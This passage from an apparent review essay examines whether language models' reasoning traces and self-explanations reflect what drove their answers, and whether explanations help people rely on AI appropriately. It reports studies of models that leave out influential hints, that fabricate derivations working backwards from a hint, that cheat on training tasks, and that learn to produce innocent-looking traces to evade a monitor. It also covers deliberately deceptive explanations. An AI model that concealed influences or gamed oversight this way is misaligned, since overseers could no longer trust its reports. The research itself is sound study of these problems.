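Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the correct multiple-choice option was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that option even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the choice.

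In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning traces before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

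Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers examined a model's internal activity while it worked on a trigonometry problem. The prompt included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a full derivation ending in 4, but the researchers found that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value to fit.

### Results from 2026

Two studies from 2026 covered many more models. Young used hints similar to those of Chen, Benton and colleagues to test 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* tested 11 models from leading developers, but calculated its main figure differently.

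| Study | Models | Answers counted | Traces that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Benton and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Those the hint changed | 25% |
| Chen, Benton and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Those the hint changed | 39% |
| Young | DeepSeek-R1 | Those the hint changed | 74.8% |
| Young | All 12 | Those the hint changed | 69.7% |
| *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* | All 11 | All, in trials without special instructions | 20.7% |

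The 20.7 per cent includes answers that the hint did not affect. In one trial, a tag in the question marked a wrong definition of GDP as "verified". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right definition and did not mention the tag. The tag had not changed the answer, so the model misreported nothing, but the omission still lowers the figure. The figure therefore measures how often models mention hints, not how often they conceal an influence.

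Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice the earlier one. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the developer may have updated the model, and that the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. The judging method can change the rate considerably. Young also tried a second method, which accepted certain key phrases as acknowledgement and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of language models. This raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for hints about a professor's opinion from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. A trace can mention the professor and still present the answer as the model's independent conclusion, so researchers have to decide whether that counts as acknowledgement.

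How often models acknowledged an influential hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4 per cent of those that offered an answer obtained through unauthorized access, but only 35.5 per cent of those in which the model was told it had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

Users who read only the final answer may see the hint acknowledged much less often than these rates suggest. Young's keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show users the full traces of their leading models.

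### What a late admission proves

After each model answered, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* asked it whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning, and requested an honest reply. In 99.4 per cent of the trials without special instructions, the model replied that it had noticed the hint. The paper interprets the gap between this figure and 20.7 per cent as deliberate omission.

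The replies are weak evidence of that. The hint is still in the conversation when the follow-up arrives, so the model can find it by rereading the question, even if the hint played no part in the first answer. The follow-up also encourages a "yes", and the paper's limitations section acknowledges that this may have inflated the figure. In a related test, models were told to look for hints before answering, and they reported finding some in 68.2 per cent of questions that contained none. Claude Opus 4 listed the presence of "Blue Whale" among the options as a possible hint about the largest mammal.

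A model can also notice a hint without being influenced by it. In the main experiment, models chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint 382 times. The paper counts 65 of these as admissions under questioning and 317 as denials. Yet only about 33 follow-up replies in the relevant trials did not confirm that the model had noticed the hint, so most of the 317 must have confirmed noticing it but denied that it mattered. Some of those denials may be true, since the study did not check what each model would have answered without the hint.

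One admission is easier to believe because the mistake was so elementary. After a hint that a usually correct user favoured Jupiter, GPT-5.2 named Jupiter as the Red Planet and cited its Great Red Spot. When questioned, it replied that the hint "may have influenced my reasoning more than I initially realized". This is probably true, but the main evidence is that GPT-5.2 would be unlikely to make this mistake without the hint, and the admission adds little to that.

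In a separate experiment, telling models in advance to look for hints made them mention the hints more often, but their accuracy fell from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent and they followed wrong hints more often. Telling them only that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference.

### What a faithful trace would need

In a paper first published in 2025 and revised in November 2026, Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a faithful trace. These can be illustrated with a model that has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. In its trace, the model calculates that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

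The first condition, causal relevance, requires each step to affect the answer. If researchers can replace a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant. The second, causal dependence, requires the answer to come from the stated reasoning. If the prompt includes the false statement "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from, the earlier steps do not explain the answer. The third, completeness, requires the trace to include every critical cause, though not every internal calculation. The fourth, soundness, requires the steps to follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

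Soundness is an odd requirement for faithfulness. Barez and colleagues say that a faithful trace must meet all four conditions, including soundness, but they also accept that a model can reason badly. A trace that accurately showed a model's mistake would surely be faithful, and especially useful to someone looking for errors.

Traces can fail these conditions without any planted hint. For example, a model may miscalculate a triangle's third side as 16 cm and later use the correct 13 cm without comment, so the trace leaves out part of the real calculation. When researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it combined a rough estimate, similar to remembering the answer to a nearby sum, with a separate calculation. Asked for its method, it described the school method of carrying the one. Barez and colleagues suggest that such mismatches are hard to avoid because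 language models process information along many paths at once, while a trace has to present a single sequence of steps.

Researchers often overlook the problem. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers involving reasoning traces, and found that 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, relied on traces as accounts of what the models under study had actually done.

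Completeness is the most disputed condition. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, since any short account of a complicated process leaves things out. They asked three small models for many traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of several traces mentioned the hint. With hints about a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90 per cent for one model with 16 traces, but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. Extra traces hardly raised this chance when the hints were hidden in tags or visual marks.

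The 90 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model mentioned the hint in a proportion p of its traces, the chance of at least one mention in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each trace has a 0.13 probability of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 independent traces mentions it is about 0.89. A user who read only one trace would still miss the hint 87 per cent of the time.

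Zaman and Srivastava separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace, and found that part of the influence could pass through a trace that never mentioned the hint. In the Jupiter example, the hint may have led the model to write about the Great Red Spot, and that passage may then have helped to produce the answer "Jupiter". The passage would be part of how the model reached its answer, but it would not show why the model went wrong. Similarly, if an applicant's postcode led the lender's system to write a one-sided assessment, the officer would need to know that, even if every sentence in the assessment had affected the decision.

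### Traces that work without making sense

Kambhampati and colleagues object to treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of thought. Models answer better after writing such text, but the researchers argue that the improvement does not depend on what the text means. Developers commonly reward models for correct answers without checking whether the text before them makes sense.

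Their main evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. The training examples included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so the researchers could automatically check whether each trace was valid. Valid traces and correct paths were only loosely correlated. The researchers then trained other models on swapped traces, in which each maze was paired with the search steps for a different maze. These models found paths at least as well as models trained on the correct traces. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces, which suggests that a consistent format mattered more than relevant content. Further training that rewarded correct paths improved the solutions without necessarily making the traces more valid.

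The length of a trace can also be misleading. Models trained on complicated mazes often produced extremely long traces even when there were no walls between the start and the goal.

These experiments show that a trace can improve answers without describing a valid route to them, but not that every trace is like this. A model trained to copy search steps for mazes is very different from one that writes out a legal argument in English, and Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may happen to be interpretable. They also found similar patterns in question-answering models, where training on incorrect traces sometimes produced better answers than training on correct ones. They advise judging an answer by checking it, which is close to Fok and Weld's position, but this does not help an auditor who needs to know why the lender refused someone.

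Kambhampati and colleagues exclude explanations written after the answer from their claim. Sarkar's argument covers those.

### Whether a model can know why it answered

Sarkar calls a language model's explanations of its own answers "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to explain. When a user asks for a reason, the model runs again and predicts the next words. If it has no access to information about how it produced the answer, its explanation cannot reflect that process. Sarkar argues that the same is true when one prompt asks for both the answer and the reason.

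The argument depends on whether the model lacks access to its earlier processing. A language model uses stored results from processing earlier words, as well as the words themselves. *Latent Introspection* (2026) includes this point in one of its prompts to a model, as a reason to reject the claim that introspection is impossible in principle. But a model with access to its earlier processing does not necessarily use it when explaining itself.

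*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model can notice a concept planted in its activations. In one example, Lindsey isolated the concept "all caps" with the same kind of subtraction that Karny and colleagues used for traits such as empathy, then added it to the activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported one immediately and linked it to shouting. It had not yet written anything that could have revealed the concept, so the information must have come from its internal state.

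In another experiment, the model's task was closer to explaining an answer. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. The model apparently used its earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant to write the word.

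These results count against Sarkar's "cannot", but most of the practical warning still holds. Even with well-chosen settings, the best models detected planted concepts only about 20 per cent of the time, and Lindsey stresses that they usually fail. Models also added details about the experience that nobody could verify. Recognising one planted concept is much simpler than reporting how debt ratio and postcode combined to produce a refusal.

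Training may improve such reports. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features represented and how particular words in a prompt affected their answers, using existing analysis methods to supply the correct descriptions. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could describe some new cases, and they generally learned to explain themselves better than other models learned to explain them. This suggests that models have some useful access to their own workings, although the training descriptions can only be as accurate as the analysis methods that produced them.

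A self-explanation can also be accurate without such access. A model might infer its reason from the question and its answer, much as an experienced colleague might guess why the officer refused someone. A correct guess by the model could still help the user.

### Tasks that need the trace

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that on hard problems, a language model may have to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps, so the written reasoning trace becomes part of the calculation. Similarly, a person can add 5, 12 and 13 mentally but needs paper for a long calculation. Researchers have read models' traces and caught the models cheating on training tasks. The cheating probably showed up in the traces because it took some planning.

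The hint test may therefore underestimate how well a model's stated reasons match how it reached the answer on such tasks, because a hint lets the model skip some of the work and rely less on the trace.

A trace is not necessarily informative just because the model performs better with it. In some experiments, models solved more problems when they wrote meaningless dots before answering, presumably because the extra text allowed more computation. A better test is to change a step in the trace and see whether the answer changes. Training can also make traces less revealing. When researchers rewarded models for traces that looked innocent to a monitor, the models learned to produce them but kept misbehaving.

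### Using self-explanations to predict a model

The hint test checks for one particular omission. Another approach measures counterfactual simulatability by asking people to predict a system's output for a slightly altered case, as Hase and Bansal did. An incomplete explanation can do well on this test if it includes enough of the criteria the system actually used.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the test to 18 language models. The models made yes-or-no judgements about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and explained them. Five other language models then predicted each model's judgement on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. Most of the cases came from real datasets and differed in no more than two features. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that explanations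 delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rose from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The average gain was 43 per cent on diabetes cases but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas. To test whether models had special knowledge of themselves, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did consistently better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The replacements still produced about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could have supplied.

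Depending on the model, between about 6 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men. A user who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

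Self-explanations may help people predict a model's answers less than they help other language models do so. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of general-knowledge questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The explanations helped when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. The study was small and GPT-4 is an old model, but the pattern resembles the illusion of understanding that other kinds of explanation produce.

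Examining a model's internal activity does not necessarily make its behaviour easier to predict. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that searches for unexpected replies to realistic prompts and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. The original names had apparently caused the error. The researchers also asked another language model to predict whether edits like this one would change a reply. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading the first model's internal activity than with the conversation alone.

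Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The skill carried over to new kinds of prompts, while training models to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. A model that could answer "Would you have approved this applicant at another address?" might be more useful to the loan officer than one that wrote a page of reasons. But the researchers point out that anyone with access to the model can test an edit directly. The lender can do this by resubmitting the application with a different postcode, but the refused applicant has only the written reasons and usually can't.

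## Do explanations help users decide when to rely on the system?

The argument for correcting users' mental models assumes that people who understand a system better will also be better at deciding when to follow it. Most experiments on reliance don't examine mental models. They show people a system's answer, with or without an explanation, and record whether people accept it. Explanations usually lead people to accept more answers, often including wrong ones. They have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones mainly when the explanations contained something they could check.

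### Predicting a system and catching its mistakes

Some early support for the last step comes from a game that Bansal and colleagues ran in 2019. Players decided, case by case, whether to accept a system's recommendation, and used the results to learn when it tended to be wrong. Players and the system did better together when the system's errors followed a simple, consistent rule, because players could learn the rule and override the system where it applied. In the loan case, the system might misjudge only self-employed applicants. An officer who knew this could check those applications by hand and accept the system's recommendations on the rest.

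A mental model like this describes when a system fails, and people can know how a system works without having one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found evidence for this in 2021 with a system that estimated the prices of New York flats. Some participants could see the formula it used, while others saw only its estimates. Those who saw a formula with two inputs were better at predicting the estimates. But seeing the formula did not help people correct serious mistakes, such as the estimate for an unusual flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Sometimes it made them worse at correcting these mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded participants.

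A person can predict an estimate using only the formula, but to notice that it is wrong, they also have to know something about flats that the formula leaves out, and think of it at the right moment.

### Why accepting more answers can look like better judgement

An explanation can make people's decisions more accurate without improving their judgement at all. Let p be the share of cases in which the system is right, a the share of its right answers that the user accepts, and c the share of its wrong answers that the user corrects. Then

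joint accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c.

Suppose the lender's system is right about 80 per cent of applicants. The officer accepts 90 per cent of its right decisions and corrects 30 per cent of its wrong ones, so joint accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. After the lender adds a persuasive explanation, the officer accepts 98 per cent of the right decisions but corrects only 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Joint accuracy rises to 0.804, although the officer catches far fewer mistakes.

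Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) shared Lai, Carton and Tan's doubts about earlier gains in joint accuracy, which had appeared only where the system alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, they ran new experiments with systems about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong.

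The same thing can happen outside the laboratory. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study in which evaluators screened real entries to a social-impact competition. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with a written explanation. The recommendations without explanations improved decisions. Adding explanations made evaluators follow the advice more often and made them less likely to challenge bad advice, but did not improve their decisions further.

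People also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In one task in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants estimated quantities with help from a language model whose advice was bad as often as it was good. Their average error was 47.0 per cent. It would have been 29.0 per cent if each person had always submitted the more accurate of their own estimate and the model's. An explanation that only made people more sceptical, or only more trusting, could not have closed this gap.

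Researchers can test whether explanations improve users' judgement or just make them defer more by choosing questions that the system answers correctly exactly half the time. If these are yes-or-no questions, users who indiscriminately accept more answers will not become more accurate on average, because they lose as much accuracy from the wrong answers as they gain from the right ones. Several of the experiments with language models use this design.

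### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictitious chatbot called Theta answered every question, and half its answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting detail, three links to sources, both, or neither. The first two columns of figures show how often people agreed with Theta. The last two show the joint accuracy that the formula gives for these results, first for a system that is right half the time, as Theta was, and then for one that is right nine times out of ten.

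| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Joint accuracy, system 50% right | Joint accuracy, system 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People did worse than chance when they saw only the answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's false answers often sounded more plausible than its true ones. Explanations increased agreement with both true and false answers. Sources increased agreement with true answers and reduced it with false ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction.

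The last column is only a projection, since people might behave differently with a more reliable system. But if the system is nearly always right, an explanation that persuades people to accept almost everything will improve their results. It will also leave them badly prepared for the remaining errors, which matters most when a single error can do serious harm.

The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When participants clicked a link, they answered 60.1 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 49.2 per cent when they did not. Those who clicked may simply have been more careful, but 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because it conflicted with the sources. Others treated the presence of links as a sign of credibility, which would be unreliable with a chatbot that invents links.

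Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. When the explanation for a wrong answer was contradictory, people's answers still agreed with Theta's 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, which may also have differed from the others in other ways.

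Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) assessed claims using evidence and an AI system's verdict. Some described the same kind of check, noticing when the explanation did not match the evidence. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

### Traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves. The participants had finished high school and saw mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged whether a language model's answers to eight problems were correct (four were wrong) and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement.

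The study had five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, and another also saw the full reasoning trace. A third saw a summary of the trace. The remaining groups saw explanations written afterwards by a different language model, which argued either for the answer or both for and against it. The researchers calculated

false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted).

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
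|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a full trace judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 53.8 per cent for people who saw only the answer. They accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. People who saw arguments on both sides also judged 60.4 per cent correctly, and false trust was highest with no explanation. The results for traces therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided arguments, are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides improved people's judgement.

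Users accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw two-sided arguments, which is an advantage when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance. The apparent benefit of traces may also be due to chance.

In 56.5 per cent of cases, participants said that the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. For the one-sided argument, the figure was 83.0 per cent, the highest for any explanation. Yet there was least reason to think that this argument showed how the system worked, because the model that wrote it had not produced the answer and was only defending it.

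People accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6 per cent when they found it unhelpful. They judged more of the answers correctly when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7 per cent, against 55.8 per cent). The answers that came with unhelpful traces were mostly wrong, so a muddled trace may be a useful warning. If so, developers who rewrite traces to make them smooth and convincing will remove that warning.

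*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested traces and summaries on a much larger scale. Its 559 participants each answered ten logic questions like those on the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with help from a chatbot that answered five correctly. They then estimated how many they had got right.

| Shown to participants | Actual score out of 10 | Estimated score | Overestimate | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
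|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 | 3.61 |
| Answer with a summary | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then the answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 | 3.80 |

The top two rows give the fairest comparison because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries significantly increased trust but made no clear difference to people's scores or to how much they overestimated those scores. In all three groups, people's estimates of their scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores.

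The low score with full traces is harder to interpret. OpenAI does not release GPT-5's full traces, so this group used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The researchers selected questions on which the two models did equally well, but the smaller model may still have written less useful traces. Participants in this group also had to press a button to see the final answer. The researchers hoped this would make people think for themselves first, but some may have answered without seeing the chatbot's final answer. The low score could reflect the length of the traces, their quality or the button.

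*What large language models know and what people think they know* found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

### Finding the faulty step

A trace could also help by showing the reader where the reasoning went wrong. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this with 50 people and six formats for presenting a solution. The researchers used only problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions, such as a wrong sum or a false premise. Participants had to pick out the faulty step or say that there was none.

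| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct solutions | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer with little reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

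Users' favourite format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the wrong one. Readers may have checked that the solution followed the plan and paid less attention to whether each step was right.

However, the mismatch between preference and performance is less general than Lim and colleagues suggest. Plain step-by-step reasoning performed best, was joint second in popularity, and was the format participants most often named as making errors easiest to detect. The series of smaller problems was equally popular and nearly as good for locating errors. Its high rate of false alarms is weak evidence against it, because each format received at most 50 judgements in this part of the study and the difference between 7.7 and 20.8 per cent comes to about three people.

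Planted errors are also easier to find than many real ones. Each altered solution contained one mistake in one place, whereas a language model may misread the question and then reason correctly from that misreading. Reasoning traces often leave out what influenced an answer, so someone can check every written step and still miss the real cause of a mistake.

### Explanations that argue for something false

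An explanation that a system writes to defend a false claim can be worse than no explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, showed 589 people 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated how true each statement was, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a true-or-false label, while others also saw an explanation. Both the labels and the explanations were sometimes deliberately deceptive.

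Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than false labels alone did. They also changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did. One possible reason is that an honest explanation often supports what the reader already thinks, which leaves less room for change. Neither an inclination to think carefully nor lower trust in AI necessarily protected people.

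People did find deceptive explanations less credible when the reasons did not logically support the conclusion. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This would help with only some deceptions, because a valid argument can start from a false premise. In an example from the paper, an AI assistant claims that vaccine production is a leading cause of climate change because two of its processes release greenhouse gases. Manufacturers do use both, but there is no evidence that these processes contribute significantly to emissions. A reader cannot catch this mistake through logic alone and needs a source on emissions, which links like those in the study by Kim and colleagues could provide.

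Danry and colleagues instructed the AI to deceive, so their results show what a dishonest company or propagandist could achieve, not how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. But a language model that gives a wrong answer without being told to deceive may justify it equally well, and the reader cannot tell the difference.

### Visual puzzles and verbal ones

The effect of an explanation also seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on visual puzzles and one on LSAT questions. In the puzzles, people had to work out which pattern of shapes completed a grid.

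In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the system's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the answer, while their confidence barely changed. After the explanation, their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent.

In the next experiment, four groups of 20 people solved ten puzzles with a system that got six of them right. One group saw only the system's answers. The other groups also saw either a written explanation, a heatmap of the important regions, or the probability the system assigned to each option. People who saw written explanations corrected 16.2 per cent of the system's errors, while people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent.

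This result is worth following up in a larger study, but it cannot establish that explanations suppress error correction. In an earlier version of the paper, Cohen, Feng and Bloch announced a "Persuasion Paradox" and reported that explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. In the later version they make neither claim, and report that the differences in error correction across the four groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). Each group saw only 80 wrong answers in total, so the percentages amount to 13 corrections against 30. The groups also used different systems. A general language model produced the written explanations and the answers they defended, while a program trained on such puzzles produced the probabilities, and that program's wrong answers may have been easier to spot.

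On the LSAT questions, GPT-5's written explanations helped most. The system was again right 60 per cent of the time, and 80 students took part in four groups. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5 per cent of the questions right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5 per cent. The explanations improved students' judgement: those who saw them accepted more of the right answers (89.2 per cent, compared with 62.5) and also corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5 per cent, compared with 27.5), whereas simply deferring more to the system would have reduced corrections. Explanations by human experts helped less, and showing probabilities did not help, partly because GPT-5 often assigned its wrong answers a probability close to 100 per cent.

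Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, whereas someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in which systems were used and how good the explanations were. The LSAT result also needs confirming, because Fernandes and colleagues found no benefit from summaries when they used similar questions, the same family of models and more than nine times as many people per group. A summary of a trace may be less useful than an explanation written for the reader. Their answer-only group also scored 62 per cent, which left less room for improvement.

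### When explanations helped

The clearest successes involve readers who could compare the explanation with something outside it. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), a system answered questions about documents and marked where it had found each answer. People could tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and when it was right they could often find the answer from the marked region alone. If the system gives the total on an invoice but marks the delivery date, the reader can see at once that something is wrong. This fits the argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer.

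The reader's own knowledge can play the same role. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, radiologists diagnosed patients with or without help from a language model. They did best when the model gave its reasoning step by step, and were also better at deciding when to follow it. Radiologists can compare each step with the scan and have the training to judge whether it makes sense.

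The same study included a format that listed several possible diagnoses, as doctors often do. Radiologists who saw this list were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. This suggests that listing several options is not enough to make people more critical. The format differs from Miller's proposal, which is to give evidence for and against each option without a recommendation.

Expertise can also make an explanation unnecessary. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues said whether they could solve each problem before seeing the system's answer. Among those who already knew the solution, people who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80.0 per cent of the time, compared with 63.6 per cent for those who also saw a trace. Among those who thought they might solve it with more time, people who saw a trace did better, at 61.7 per cent compared with 47.4 per cent for the answer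 alone. These subgroups were small, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who knows the solution only needs to compare two answers, while someone with partial knowledge can use the trace to fill the gaps.

Accurate signals of uncertainty can help people who cannot check an answer themselves. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of the explanation reflected how confident the model was. This works only if the model's confidence predicts its accuracy well, which it did not on the LSAT questions that Cohen and colleagues used.

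### What the reliance experiments leave out

These experiments measure trust, acceptance, accuracy and error detection, but they almost never measure whether people's mental models of the system improved. Lim and colleagues asked which steps of a solution mattered most, but that tests whether people understood the text, not the system that wrote it. Both Palod and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues asked people how well they felt they understood. None of the language-model experiments had participants predict what the system would do with a new question.

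A person can therefore do well in these tests with a poor mental model. Someone who follows a link and finds that Theta was wrong about Brazil has corrected one answer, but may still believe that Theta looks up every fact before replying. The flat-price experiments showed that a person can also do badly with a good mental model. Good results in a reliance experiment are evidence that an explanation helped with those decisions, but they are not evidence either way about whether it did so by correcting the user's mental model.

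Druce and colleagues' study of StarCraft players comes closer to supporting the whole argument, because the players' understanding and results improved together. But the players were taught about weaknesses that directly affected the game. They would have learned much less about when to take back control from an explanation of each input's average importance.

The lender could test the missing step directly by giving one group of loan officers faithful explanations of past decisions, a second group only a record of which kinds of applicant the system had misjudged, and a third group neither. All the officers would then predict the system's decisions on new applicants, without seeing any explanations, and afterwards choose which decisions to overrule. Some of the new applicants should come from a period when borrowers' circumstances had changed enough to make the old record of errors unreliable.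 If the officers with explanations predicted the system better and also caught more of its new mistakes than those with only the record, the likely reason would be their better mental model. If they predicted it better but caught no more mistakes, the lender would do better to spend its money on keeping the record of errors up to date.
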